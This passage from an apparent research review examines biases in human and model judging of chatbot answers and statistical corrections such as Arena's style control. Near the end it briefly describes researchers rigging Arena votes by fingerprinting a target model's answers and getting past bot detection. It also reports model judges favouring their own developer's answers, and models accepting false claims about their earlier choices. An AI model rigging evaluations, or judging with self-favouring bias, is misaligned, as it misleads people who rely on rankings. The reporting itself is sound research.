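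Neither result shows that people chose better from six options. Asking raters to rank four answers instead of comparing two may cause similar overload when time is short, but a designer should check for it by measuring the accuracy of the rankings rather than the raters' satisfaction.

Overconfidence can also make people stop too early, even without a deadline. A rater who overestimates her ability may believe she has seen enough and vote on little evidence. Unskilled people may be especially prone to overestimating their ability (the Dunning-Kruger effect). In the original 1999 study, people who scored around the 12th percentile on tests of humour, grammar and logic put themselves around the 62nd.

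Part of that gap may be a statistical artefact. If everyone guesses they are slightly above average, the lowest scorers will be furthest from the truth even if they know as much about their own ability as others do. The practical problem for an evaluation is the same, though, because a rater who wrongly thinks she can judge a program won't ask for help.

More time would help this rater little, even though the four-source scheme links the effect to haste, because she already thinks she has finished. A few practice questions with known answers might help more, if she sees her score.

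### Which remedies researchers have tested

Minimum times have the best evidence, but it is modest. The fixed 30-second display clearly improved agreement among the American workers in Maddalena's study but only slightly among the Indian ones. Wu and Aji's paid workers favoured long wrong answers despite a 20-second wait, but there was no comparison group that could submit at once, so we don't know whether the wait helped. A waiting period also can't make workers read, because they can spend it in another browser tab.

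Tie buttons are common. Evidence that they reduce bias is harder to find, but in principle they should. Suppose that raters see no difference in 30% of pairs, pick the left answer in 65% of those when forced to choose, and split evenly on the rest. The left side then gets 54.5% of all votes. If raters instead use a tie button whenever they see no difference, and each tie counts as half a win, the left side's share falls to 50%. However, a tie button also gives a satisficing rater a quick way to avoid reading two answers that really do differ. To find out which effect is larger, a site could show the button to a random half of its raters and compare both groups' votes with an answer key.

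Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing, but also for finishing, and a worker can still skim and use the spare time for something else. None of the studies above compared hourly pay with pay per item for the same task. A trial comparing the two would need to keep average earnings equal, since otherwise a better result might come from paying people more.

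## Memory, earlier items and changed ratings

A rater with plenty of time still relies on her memory. By the end of a long second answer, she may have forgotten details of the first. After a long chat, she may have forgotten how it began. After she has rated forty answers, her standard for a good one may have drifted. If someone asks her to explain a vote, she also has to remember her reasons.

### Two answers read one after the other

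Timing helps predict whether the first item has the advantage (primacy) or the last one (recency). In a 1959 experiment, Norman Miller and Donald Campbell had people read the arguments for the two sides of a lawsuit. The second side had the advantage when people read it a week after the first and judged immediately, but the first side had the advantage when people read both together and judged a week later. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022), a comparison of methods for rating chatbots, cites this work to support the point that recency is more prominent when people judge without delay.

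Raters usually vote as soon as they finish reading, so forgetting should favour the answer they read second, at least when the answers are long. Arena corrects for an advantage held by the answer on the left, which most visitors presumably read first. Forgetting is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of that advantage.

The health-search studies mentioned earlier disagree about whether primacy or recency is stronger. Azzopardi suggests that primacy dominates unless people examine many results, in which case recency may become stronger. Testing this would require varying how many results people read. The number of pages supporting each answer also matters, since searchers who encountered many correct answers were more likely to answer correctly.

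A researcher could test whether an error's position affects votes on chatbot answers by moving one serious error from the start of an 800-word answer to the end. She would need to check that raters read to the end, because missing a late error by skimming is not a memory effect. She could also hide the first answer from half of the raters while they read the second. None of the model comparisons described so far included either test.

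### A standard that moves

Raters who score answers one at a time base their standard partly on what they have already seen. Scholer, Kelly and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of threshold priming and need for cognition on relevance calibration*, had 82 people judge how relevant documents were to a topic. The first batch was highly relevant for one group, moderately relevant for another and irrelevant for a third. Everyone then judged the same mixed batch, so differences in document quality can't explain why people who had started with irrelevant documents gave the later ones higher scores. This effect, in which early items influence the standard applied to later ones, is called threshold priming. The study covered only three topics.

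*Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification* (Roegiest and Cormack, 2016) also varied the surrounding documents. People judged 42% of the test documents relevant when a program had picked the surrounding documents for their likely relevance, but 54% of the same test documents when the surrounding ones were chosen at random or because the program was unsure about them.

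In both experiments, documents received lower scores when they appeared among good ones. Psychologists call this a contrast effect. The opposite is assimilation, in which a score moves towards the previous one. Suppose a mediocre answer deserves 5 out of 10, and the rater shifts her score by a tenth of the gap between this answer and the one before it. If the previous answer deserved 9, she would give this one 5.4 under assimilation and 4.6 under contrast.

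| Previous answer | Score with contrast | Score with assimilation |
|---|---|---|
| Poor (2) | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Mediocre (5) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Excellent (9) | 4.6 | 5.4 |

If a designer always shows model X right after a weak model and model Y right after a strong one, and X and Y are both mediocre, contrast gives X a lead of 0.7 points that more raters wouldn't remove.

Comparing two responses side by side partly protects against the effect of earlier items on the rater's standard. Both responses follow the same earlier pair, so a higher or lower standard applies to both and doesn't change which one wins. The standard still matters if the rater can vote "both are bad".

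Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for both effects in existing crowdsourced data. They fitted a formula of this form:

current score = b₀ + b₁ × previous score + b₂ × expert score

If workers judge each item on its merits, b₁ is zero. Assimilation makes it positive, while contrast and the gambler's fallacy (the belief that a "false" item is due after several "true" ones) make it negative.

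For yes-or-no labels, b₁ was negative. In a task about which of two events happened first, it was −0.57 among reasonably accurate workers. Under the version of the formula for these labels, a worker's odds of giving a label were about 43% lower if she had just given that label than if she had just given the other one. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the reduction was about 16%.

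Workers who scored machine translations on a 100-point slider showed assimilation instead. The coefficient was small for good workers (0.030) and much larger for workers the researchers had rejected for poor quality (0.192). Among good workers, it fell from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-item batch to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because their standards had become stable.

Translations that followed a high-scored one received scores 0.18 standard deviations above those that followed a low-scored one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, because all 15 had seen the items in the same order. These gaps may be too large, since they don't adjust for the quality of the current translation, and good translations may have followed other good ones by chance. A coefficient of 0.030 would produce a gap of only about 0.07. But that coefficient is probably too small,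 because Mathur and colleagues had no expert scores for the translations and instead used the workers' average, which contains the bias the workers shared.

Their remedy is to give each worker a separate random order, so that the errors differ from worker to worker and average out. They did not test it, but the argument rests on simple arithmetic and the change takes almost no extra work. The usual practice of shuffling a batch once and showing everybody the same order doesn't make the errors average out.

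Scholer and colleagues recommend showing raters several levels of quality early on. For chatbots, this could mean a practice round with a poor, a middling and an excellent answer. The designer's choice of examples would then set the raters' standard, so she should choose them before she knows which model wrote them. She could also repeat a few of these examples later in the batch, and lower scores the second time would show that the raters' standard had drifted.

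Randomising the order of items can't prevent drift that affects every rater alike, such as drift caused by fatigue. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) analysed labels from 908 people who each judged up to 50 tweets. They estimate that raters were 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive. Raters may have become tired or bored, or early tweets may have made later ones seem mild.

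The drift is somewhat uncertain because each tweet kept the same position for all of its roughly 15 raters, and the analysis treats 44,550 labels as independent although they concern only 3,000 tweets. If slightly nastier tweets happened to appear early, the trend would look more certain than it is. Task layout also mattered more than order. In earlier work by the same team, splitting the two questions about each tweet across two screens changed the rates by five to seven points.

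*AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) reports that language models also showed threshold priming when they judged documents in batches. A study designer can give a model each document in a fresh session, which isn't possible with a person.

### How a long chat becomes one vote

A vote on a whole conversation combines many impressions. According to the peak-end rule, people judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last one. In a 1993 experiment, Kahneman and colleagues had people hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people did this for 60 seconds plus 30 more, during which the water became slightly less cold. Most of them chose to repeat the longer trial, although it involved more pain in total.

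Liu and Han (2020), in *Investigating Reference Dependence Effects on User Search Interaction and Satisfaction*, found a similar pattern in three sets of search records, where people's satisfaction with a whole session depended significantly on its peak and end. But the sessions averaged fewer than three queries each (5,225 queries from 1,840 sessions), so the peak and the end make up most of the experience and may even be the same query. The last query also often finds what the person needed, which is a good reason to give it more weight.

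Two studies of chatbots found that later replies count for more. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations*, crowdworkers exchanged six messages each with a chatbot, marked every reply, and then scored the whole chat from 1 to 5. The marks for later replies were more closely related to the final score. This could be a recency effect, but every chat began with "Hi!", and the first replies were mostly greetings, which reveal little about a chatbot.

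Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2021), in *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation*, also found that later turns had more effect on overall ratings. Their data included 687 spoken conversations that the users had rated. Annotators marked each reply in these conversations as acceptable or not and gave their own overall ratings. The average mark correlated reasonably well with the annotators' overall ratings but not with the users'. Ghazarian and colleagues point out that users may have forgotten parts of a spoken chat, while annotators could reread it. However, the annotators' marks and overall ratings should agree anyway, because the same people gave both. The users also knew what they had wanted from the conversation.

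Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, used 6,474 replies from chats about recipes, gifts, travel and learning, which 90 users scored one by one. They argue that a few key turns may dominate a user's experience and that a score for the whole conversation can't show which ones. Their argument fits the peak-end rule, but they did not test the rule, because they did not compare the scores for single replies with a rating of the whole chat.

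Such a test would also be harder to interpret on Arena, because visitors decide when to vote. Someone who keeps asking until one model makes an obvious mistake will vote right after the mistake. The last exchange then matters because it contained the deciding mistake, not because the visitor forgot the earlier ones. A researcher could avoid this by fixing the number of turns, using unrelated questions, and comparing votes when the same bad reply comes in the middle with votes when it comes at the end.

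Users who rate a conversation from memory can prefer a different model than they would if they rated each turn. Suppose model A's five replies each deserve a 6, while model B's deserve 4, 9, 4, 4 and 7. A has the higher average, 6 to 5.6. But if a user judging from memory averages only the best reply and the last, B wins 8 to 6. That would be a poor way to judge help with a tax return, where any weak reply could cost money, but it could be reasonable for a user naming her bakery, who may need only one brilliant suggestion.

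Designers can reduce the role of memory by collecting votes after every reply. *Human Evaluation of Conversations* tested one such method, in which workers chose between two models' replies at each turn and the chat continued from the chosen reply. The chat history therefore mixed replies from both models, which makes it harder to see whether either model repeats or contradicts itself over a whole chat.

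The method of combining votes can also change the size of a model's lead. When the researchers compared a chatbot with a version of itself that could give shorter replies, the original won 63% of the individual choices. Ignoring the first turn and giving each conversation to the model that won more turns raised its share to 74%, though the ranking didn't change in this case.

### The same rater, asked twice

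To find out how stable a rater's standard is, a researcher can ask her to judge the same item again. Elangovan and colleagues cite a study of recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products, in which 65% of users changed a rating even after a short interval. The figure counts users, so the ratings themselves may have been fairly stable. For example, if each user rated five items again and had a 19% chance of changing each rating, the share of users who changed at least one would be

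1 − 0.81⁵ ≈ 65%

In that case, 81% of the ratings would have stayed the same.

People are most consistent about very good and very bad items and least consistent about those in between. The scale may explain part of this, since a rater can only lower a 5 but can move a 3 in either direction. Elangovan and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to uncertainty and expect a similar problem in comparisons, when a rater without a strong opinion chooses "A is marginally better than B". Arena often has to separate models of nearly equal strength, so many of its votes may come from raters without a strong opinion.

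Changed ratings are noise if they rise as often as they fall. They point to a bias if ratings in the second round are higher or lower on average, for instance because raters have become stricter. A researcher therefore needs to compare the averages of the two rounds as well as count the changes. Consistent raters can also be biased, since a rater who always picks the longer answer will make the same choice both times.

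If the retest comes after five minutes, a rater may repeat her score because she remembers it, but if it comes after five months, her taste may have changed. Mixing the repeats in with many other items helps with the memory problem. The translation batches that Mathur and colleagues analysed did this. Every hundred items included ten repeated translations, ten human translations and ten deliberately damaged ones. Researchers used these items to identify careless workers, since a careful worker should give the two copies of a translation similar scores and mark the damaged versions down.

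Elangovan and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from recommender systems that keeps a user's repeated ratings only if they are close together, then uses the milder one. Using the milder rating does little harm when recommending films. When evaluating language models, the method would turn a 1 and a 2 into a 2, making a bad answer look better, and would discard the items on which raters were least certain. Averaging the two ratings avoids both problems.

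### Defending a vote one did not cast

People can also lose track of which option they chose. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, participants picked the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice. Before the explanation, the experimenters sometimes secretly swapped in the face they had rejected. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, a failure psychologists call choice blindness, and many gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

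In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with AI-written answers. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs. After four of each participant's votes, the next page showed the rejected answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. Participants did not object in 91% of the 200 swaps. The answers had at most 500 characters, so their length does not explain the missed swaps.

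One pair of answers explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose the answer that traced the name to the planet Venus and rejected the one that described Lucifer itself as a planet. When the rejected answer was presented as the participant's own choice, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

The 91% probably overstates how many people failed to notice. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant mentioned it in the justification, and a paid worker who notices one may suspect a glitch and carry on without mentioning it. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine who hadn't objected to any described them in a questionnaire afterwards. Some justifications also fitted the original choice better than the answer on the screen.

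Many preferences may have been weak to begin with, leaving participants little to remember. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time.

Wu's experiment shows that a sensible written reason is weak evidence of why someone voted as they did. This matters to designers who use such reasons to check the quality of votes, and is a further problem for the reflection test. Wu concludes that choice blindness threatens the data used to train models, but the experiment doesn't show this directly, because participants voted before the swap and ordinary rating sites don't swap answers after a vote. To test whether the votes were unstable, Wu could have shown participants the same pairs again and counted how many repeated their original vote.

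Showing raters an incorrect record of their votes might still influence their later votes. Wu cites research in which people's manipulated choices between faces carried over into later choices, though the same may not happen with text.

Wu also calmly told 15 language models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine of them accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time when their earlier choice and reasoning were still in the conversation. Removing the reasoning but keeping the choice raised DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate from 1.5% to 52%.

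Human raters could have a similar record if the justification page showed both answers and marked the chosen one. Wu recommends going further by having raters state their criteria before they vote. Raters then can't make up those criteria to excuse their vote, but writing them down may change how they vote, since a rater who has just written "accuracy" may look harder for errors.

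## How biased votes change a ranking of models, and what corrects it

A vote based on a text's length or its side of the screen doesn't harm a leaderboard if a vote with the opposite mistake offsets it. Checklists like the one by Draws and colleagues help a designer guess which biases might affect her task, but not whether they will change the winner. That depends on how many raters share a bias and whether it consistently favours the same model.

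### When a bias cancels out

Suppose model A deserves 40% of the votes against model B, meaning that it gets 40% from raters who judge both answers on their merits. These make up 70% of the raters. The other 30% always pick the answer on the left. If a researcher always shows A on the left, its share of the votes is

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.58

and the worse model wins. If she shuffles the sides, A is on the left only half the time, so it gets half of the biased votes:

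0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.43

B now wins, as it should, though with 57% of the votes rather than 60%.

Shuffling doesn't help if the 30% pick the longer answer instead, perhaps because they take length as a sign of quality. If A's answers are always longer than B's, A again wins 58% of the votes, whichever side its answers appear on.

| What 30% of raters always pick | How the answers appear | A's share of votes |
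|---|---|---|
| The left answer | A always on the left | 58% |
| The left answer | Sides shuffled | 43% |
| The longer answer | A always longer, sides shuffled | 58% |
| The longer answer | Each model longer half the time | 43% |

Collecting more votes doesn't correct the 58%. Shuffling does if the bias is towards the left, but it has a price, because a smaller lead takes more votes to detect. If the better model's share is w, the margin of error shrinks to the size of its lead over 50% after about

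n = 1.96² × w(1 − w) / (w − 0.5)²

votes, where 1.96 is the usual multiplier for a 95% margin. That is 92 votes for a share of 60% and 192 for a share of 57%, or roughly twice as many. More generally, if a share s of raters vote by position alone, shuffling shrinks a lead to 1 − s of its true size and multiplies the votes needed by about 1/(1 − s)². In Copilot Arena, where position may have decided 72% of the votes, this would mean about thirteen times as many. Ordinary noise has a similar cost, as with Eickhoff's anchored labels, which made rankings of search systems less precise.

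A bias that always favours the worse model reverses the result once the share of biased raters exceeds

(0.5 − d) / (1 − d)

where d is the share of votes the worse model deserves. For A, which deserves 40%, that is one rater in six. Leading models are much closer than this. On 22 November 2026, Arena put Gemini 4 Carbon seven points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon on its leaderboard for text, so Argon should win about 49% of the votes between them. If those scores were free of bias and Argon always wrote the longer answer, it would take only 2% of raters who always choose the longer answer to close the gap.

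### Majority votes and shared mistakes

Researchers often ask several people to judge the same pair and keep the majority's choice. This works well if each rater is more likely to be right than wrong. Three independent raters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 64.8% of the time. But if each is wrong 60% of the time, the same calculation gives the probability of a wrong majority:

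0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

If each rater independently has a 60% chance of choosing the wrong answer, the majority of 25 raters will choose it about 85% of the time. Raters who do well overall can still be wrong this often on one type of pair, such as a polished false answer against a plain true one. Counting every vote separately would at least preserve the 40% of votes that were correct, which a majority label discards.

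Vercammen, Marcoci and Burgman (2021), in *Pre-screening workers to overcome bias amplification in online labour markets*, tested this with 95 online workers from the United Kingdom and the United States. Each worker answered reasoning questions independently. The researchers then drew 1,000 random groups of each size from 1 to 25 workers and took each group's most popular answer.

Some questions asked whether a conclusion followed logically from two statements, and in four of them, logic and common sense led to opposite answers. An argument of this kind is "All birds lay eggs. Sparrows lay eggs. Therefore, sparrows are birds." The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, since the two statements would also be true if sparrows were fish. On these four questions, workers were wrong 63.7% of the time on average, and larger groups did worse than smaller ones.

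On another test, with nine questions about probability and evidence, workers were right only 40.4% of the time, but larger groups generally did better. Workers gave several different wrong answers to most of these questions, so the right answer could be the most popular without a majority. In a side-by-side comparison without a tie button, every mistaken rater votes for the same wrong answer, so the right answer needs a majority to win.

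Vercammen and colleagues also gave workers a short test of whether they resist a tempting wrong answer, with four questions similar to the bat-and-ball problem. Only 35 workers got at least two right. In groups drawn from these 35, accuracy on the four logic questions rose with group size instead of falling. Workers took a little over two minutes on average to finish the test, so it would add little time.

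The evidence for screening is weaker than the evidence for the effect of group size. Vercammen and colleagues had originally planned to study only group size, and the reversal is based on four questions. People who do well on one set of trick questions would also be expected to do well on another, but it is unknown whether they would resist a confident tone or a long answer. If a leaderboard is meant to represent ordinary users, a test that excludes nearly two-thirds of them changes what the leaderboard measures.

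### Adding position and style to the Bradley-Terry model

A researcher can also leave the raters alone and estimate the bias from their votes. The extended Bradley-Terry model adds a term for position and one for each difference in style:

P(left wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + p + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + …)))

Here a is the strength of the model on the left, b is the strength of the model on the right, and p is the advantage of being on the left. Each z measures a difference between the two answers, such as length, and each g is the weight raters give it. A computer estimates the strengths, p and the weights together from the votes. If p and all the weights are zero, this is the basic formula.

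In the example with shuffled sides, A wins 58% of the votes on the left and 28% on the right. The logarithms of the corresponding odds are 0.32 and −0.94, which gives two equations:

a − b + p = 0.32

a − b − p = −0.94

Adding them and halving the result gives a − b = −0.31, so B is stronger. Subtracting them and halving gives p = 0.63. Without any advantage from position, A would then win 42% of the votes, which is closer to the deserved 40% than the raw 43%. The correction's accuracy depends on how well the formula describes the bias. The formula assumes that position shifts every rater's choice equally, but in the example it completely determines the choices of 30% of raters and doesn't affect the rest.

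If A is always on the left and there are only two models, the votes reveal the sum a − b + p but not its parts. A share of 58% could mean that A is better and position doesn't matter, or that A is worse and position matters a great deal. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, work out when the two can be separated. If the comparisons link all the models, it is enough to show a single pair in both orders. Three models can also be enough when each pair appears in only one order. With A to the left of B, B to the left of C, and C to the left of A, the strengths cancel:

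(a − b + p) + (b − c + p) + (c − a + p) = 3p

Cai and colleagues point out that if the sides are shuffled and p is left out, the averaged votes no longer fit the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose A is one unit stronger than B, B is one unit stronger than C, and being on the left is worth two units, so the left side wins 88% of votes between equally strong models. This bias is about as strong as Copilot Arena's. With shuffled sides, A beats B in 61% of votes, and B beats C in 61%. Multiplying the odds from these two results predicts that A beats C in 71% of votes, but A actually wins 74%. The order is still right, and the error would be much smaller with a weaker position bias.

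In May 2026, Arena introduced a correction for the left side that adds such a term for comparisons that interrupt an ordinary chat. It also added a term for another bias it found in these votes, an advantage for models from the same company as the model the visitor had been talking to. Calling this advantage a bias is a judgment, because the visitor may be used to that company's style, but a related model may also continue the conversation better.

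### Style control on Arena

Style control is the part of the extended model that deals with length and formatting. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced it in August 2024. As Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain, the first version measured four features of each answer: its length, headings, bold text and lists. They define the difference in length as

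z = (length of left answer − length of right answer) / (sum of both lengths)

This makes 20 extra tokens matter more when the answers are short. Between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, z is about 0.02, but between answers of 40 and 20 it is 0.33.

The ranking method can estimate the weight for length because the difference in length between two models' answers varies across many comparisons. If a model wins more often when its answer is longer, the method attributes those extra wins to length. The resulting scores predict which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

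Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. In the 2024 ranking, controlling for style moved the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie for first place with the then-current version of ChatGPT.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) shows the effect of each correction separately. Scale AI, which supplies training data, runs a chat service that occasionally asks users to compare their current model's answer with another model's. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer won 20% of the time, while those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Scale AI corrects for length, formatting and loading time. The table gives some of the ranks, which models can share if their margins of error overlap.

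| Model | No style control | Loading time only | Length only | Formatting only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The Gemini models often wrote long answers and fell in the ranking when Scale AI controlled for length. OpenAI's o3 often answered without formatting, so it rose from ninth to fifth when Scale AI controlled only for formatting. With all three corrections it was ninth again, which shows that corrections can offset each other and leave a model's rank unchanged.

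These results concern models from 2024 and 2025. Arena still uses style control, according to its FAQ, but its overview of the text leaderboard for November 2026 gives only one score per model, so it doesn't show how far the correction moves the current leaders. Even a small correction could reorder many of them, because the models in fifth to tenth place were within six points of each other. With a six-point gap, the stronger model should win about 51 votes in 100.

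### What style control may remove

Li and colleagues acknowledge the main objection to their method. A model that writes out its reasoning step by step produces longer answers, and it may also be right more often. If so, the weight for length partly reflects the value of the reasoning, and the correction removes some of that value along with any preference for long texts.

In an invented example, raters' liking for length adds 35 points to any long answer, and useful extra detail adds another 70. Half of the models that write long answers add useful detail and gain 105 points, while the other half add padding and gain 35. The computed average gain is about 70, twice the effect of raters' liking for length.

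| Compared with an equally good but concise model | Raw lead | Lead after correction | Deserved lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds useful detail | 105 | 35 | 70 |
| Adds padding | 35 | −35 | 0 |

Style control leaves both long-winded models 35 points too low. It still ranks them correctly against each other, since it subtracts the same amount from both, but it gives the concise model an unfair advantage. Without the correction, both long-winded models would be 35 points too high. Which error is larger in practice depends on how much of the extra text is useful.

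Controlling for loading time can also remove a real difference in quality. Users tended to prefer slower answers, and Scale AI suspects that they take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. But "thinking" models are slow because they work through a problem before they answer, and Scale AI found that thinking improved a model's results on difficult prompts. Controlling for loading time alone moved the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second to seventh place, and some of that fall may have come from removing the benefit of thinking.

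There is also no obvious place to stop adding terms. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a later post by Chen, Chiang and colleagues at Arena, extended the method from formatting to emotional tone. Li and colleagues write that it is partly a matter of interpretation which factors count as confounders, meaning factors to remove from the comparison.

A single weight may not suit every kind of question either. In August 2025, Arena switched its web search leaderboard back to the ordinary formula because style affected votes differently there.

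Style control is still useful despite this objection, because the corrected and uncorrected rankings are useful for different purposes. Someone choosing a chatbot will get its answers at their usual length, so the uncorrected ranking may better predict which one she will like. A developer who wants to know whether a new model has improved or only become wordier learns more from seeing both. Li and colleagues planned randomised trials to measure the effect of length and formatting directly.

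### Careless and dishonest votes

Some voters choose carelessly and have no preference that a formula could correct. To simulate them, Zhao, Rush and Goyal, in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, took about 55,000 released votes on 64 models, treated them as correct, and replaced some with random votes. With 10% random votes, one of the three models they tracked rose from 39th to 34th place, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed at 21st.

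Random votes should bring the models' scores closer together without favouring any model, so the changes of five places are probably due to a shortage of data. The three models appeared in fewer than 10% of the comparisons, and the model that rose five places with 10% random votes had fallen two places with 5%. Arena's text leaderboard now uses more than nine million votes, so the same share of random votes should move its models less, except where they are almost tied.

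Votes that always support one model are a different problem, because more data doesn't reduce their effect. Zhao and colleagues tested three target models, and when 10% of votes always supported the target, the models rose by four, seven and nine places. Between two equal models, such votes raise the favoured model's share of the vote from 50% to 55%, a gain of about 35 rating points. In November 2026, first and fifteenth place on Arena's text leaderboard were 34 points apart. A habit shared by 10% of honest voters would have the same effect if it always favoured one model.

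Hiding the models' names doesn't prevent this kind of cheating. Zhao and colleagues wrote a program that used a model's internal probabilities to recognise its answers. It identified at least 91% of the target model's answers, and wrongly attributed between 10% and 13% of other models' answers to that model. The method requires access to the model, but the model's developer has that access and a motive to cheat. In October 2024, the researchers also got past the live site's bot detection and submitted 100 automated votes, all ties to avoid distorting the ranking.

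In September 2025, Arena added a filter that removes the votes of users with statistically unusual voting patterns. Such filters may catch someone who votes at random for weeks, but a few careless votes are hard to tell from honest disagreement. Zhao and colleagues asked four motivated students to judge answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system, with no time limit. The students' agreement never exceeded 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance. A filter that discarded every vote that differed from the majority would therefore discard many careful ones.

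### Whether model judges avoid these biases

A model judge, a language model that compares answers in place of a person, can be biased even though it doesn't get bored or have personal worries. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judge 27,734 pairs of answers that people had already judged. They left out prompts with an objectively correct answer. The models agreed with the people about 70% of the time.

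That figure is hard to interpret alone, since two people often disagree too. The direction of the disagreements is more informative. GPT-5.1 preferred answers from OpenAI, its developer, 12 percentage points more often than people did. This doesn't prove it recognised OpenAI's answers. Wedgwood and colleagues think differences in how models handle inappropriate requests explain part of the gap. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave less credit than people did to answers that complied with such requests.

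On two Reddit forums for academic and legal advice, GPT-5.1's choices matched users' preferences only about 30% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. In the academic forum, users tended to prefer short, informal comments, while the model tended to pick long, formal ones. However, Reddit users also gave high scores to automatic replies that linked to outside resources, so their votes may not measure the quality of advice.

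Programmers and model judges also disagreed about length in the comparison by Mittal and colleagues. In chat answers, the judges favoured longer explanations of code, while the programmers favoured shorter ones. Using a model judge there would have made any bias towards length worse. The best of the 13 judges matched the programmers' choices only 6 to 18 percentage points more often than guessing, depending on the task, and those figures exclude verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places.

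Counting those verdicts as errors lowers the scores sharply. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on code completions drops from 68% to 56%, which implies that it gave no consistent verdict on about 18% of the pairs. On edits to existing code, that share is about 28%. Judges trained for evaluation were often less consistent than general-purpose models.

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) examined length and then position. Four model judges compared summaries of 200 science articles from *The Guardian*, and the longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs. The summarising models then revised their texts until nearly all were close to a tenth of the article's length. After the revision, the longer summary won 57%, although the winner was only about one word longer on average.

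This approach changes the texts rather than the scores, so it doesn't depend on a formula for how length affects votes. Like style control, though, it doesn't fully separate bias from quality. Shortening a summary can remove useful facts as well as padding, so some of the drop from 74% to 57% may come from the lost facts.

Zarei and colleagues showed judges pairs of summaries of nearly equal length, in both orders, and required them to pick a winner. Depending on the judge and the layout, 24% to 53% of verdicts flipped when the order changed. Judges usually favoured whichever summary was next to the article. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders for 52% of the pairs and the second in both orders for 1%. When the article came last, it favoured the second summary. Saving effort may explain why some people prefer the left answer, but it doesn't explain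 why a program's preference would move with the article.

Allowing the judges to answer "equal" often made their verdicts less consistent, because many then chose a winner in one order and a tie in the other. The best results came from adding both this option and a written analysis of each summary to a method that judges one quality at a time. This produced 44% to 65% fewer inconsistent verdicts than the same method without either addition. But the judges called 51% to 67% of the comparisons equal in both orders and chose the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29%. Consistency alone doesn't make a judge useful for ranking, since a judge that always answered "equal" would be perfectly consistent. Zarei and colleagues had no human votes to show whether the summaries were equally good.

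Position bias is easier to measure and cancel in model judges than in human ones, because a model judge starts each session afresh, so a researcher can show it the same pair in both orders. Swapping the order does not correct length bias or a judge's preference for its own developer's models.

Cai and colleagues treat position bias and disagreement with people as separate problems. They collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 model judges, estimated each judge's position bias, and used a smaller number of human votes to adjust the combined result. When 95% of the pairs appeared in only one order, a method that ignored position became much less accurate at predicting human votes, while the accuracy of their method remained stable.

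Their mathematics also shows that if people share the model judges' ranking and differ only in how large they consider the gaps between models, a researcher has to estimate just one number from human votes instead of a strength for each model. With 20 models and many human votes, this makes the expected prediction error about 19 times smaller than using the human votes alone. But if the judges' ranking differs from people's, part of the error remains however many human votes the researcher adds. Cai and colleagues' adaptive method relies less on the judges when the human votes contradict them, but it needs enough human votes to do this.
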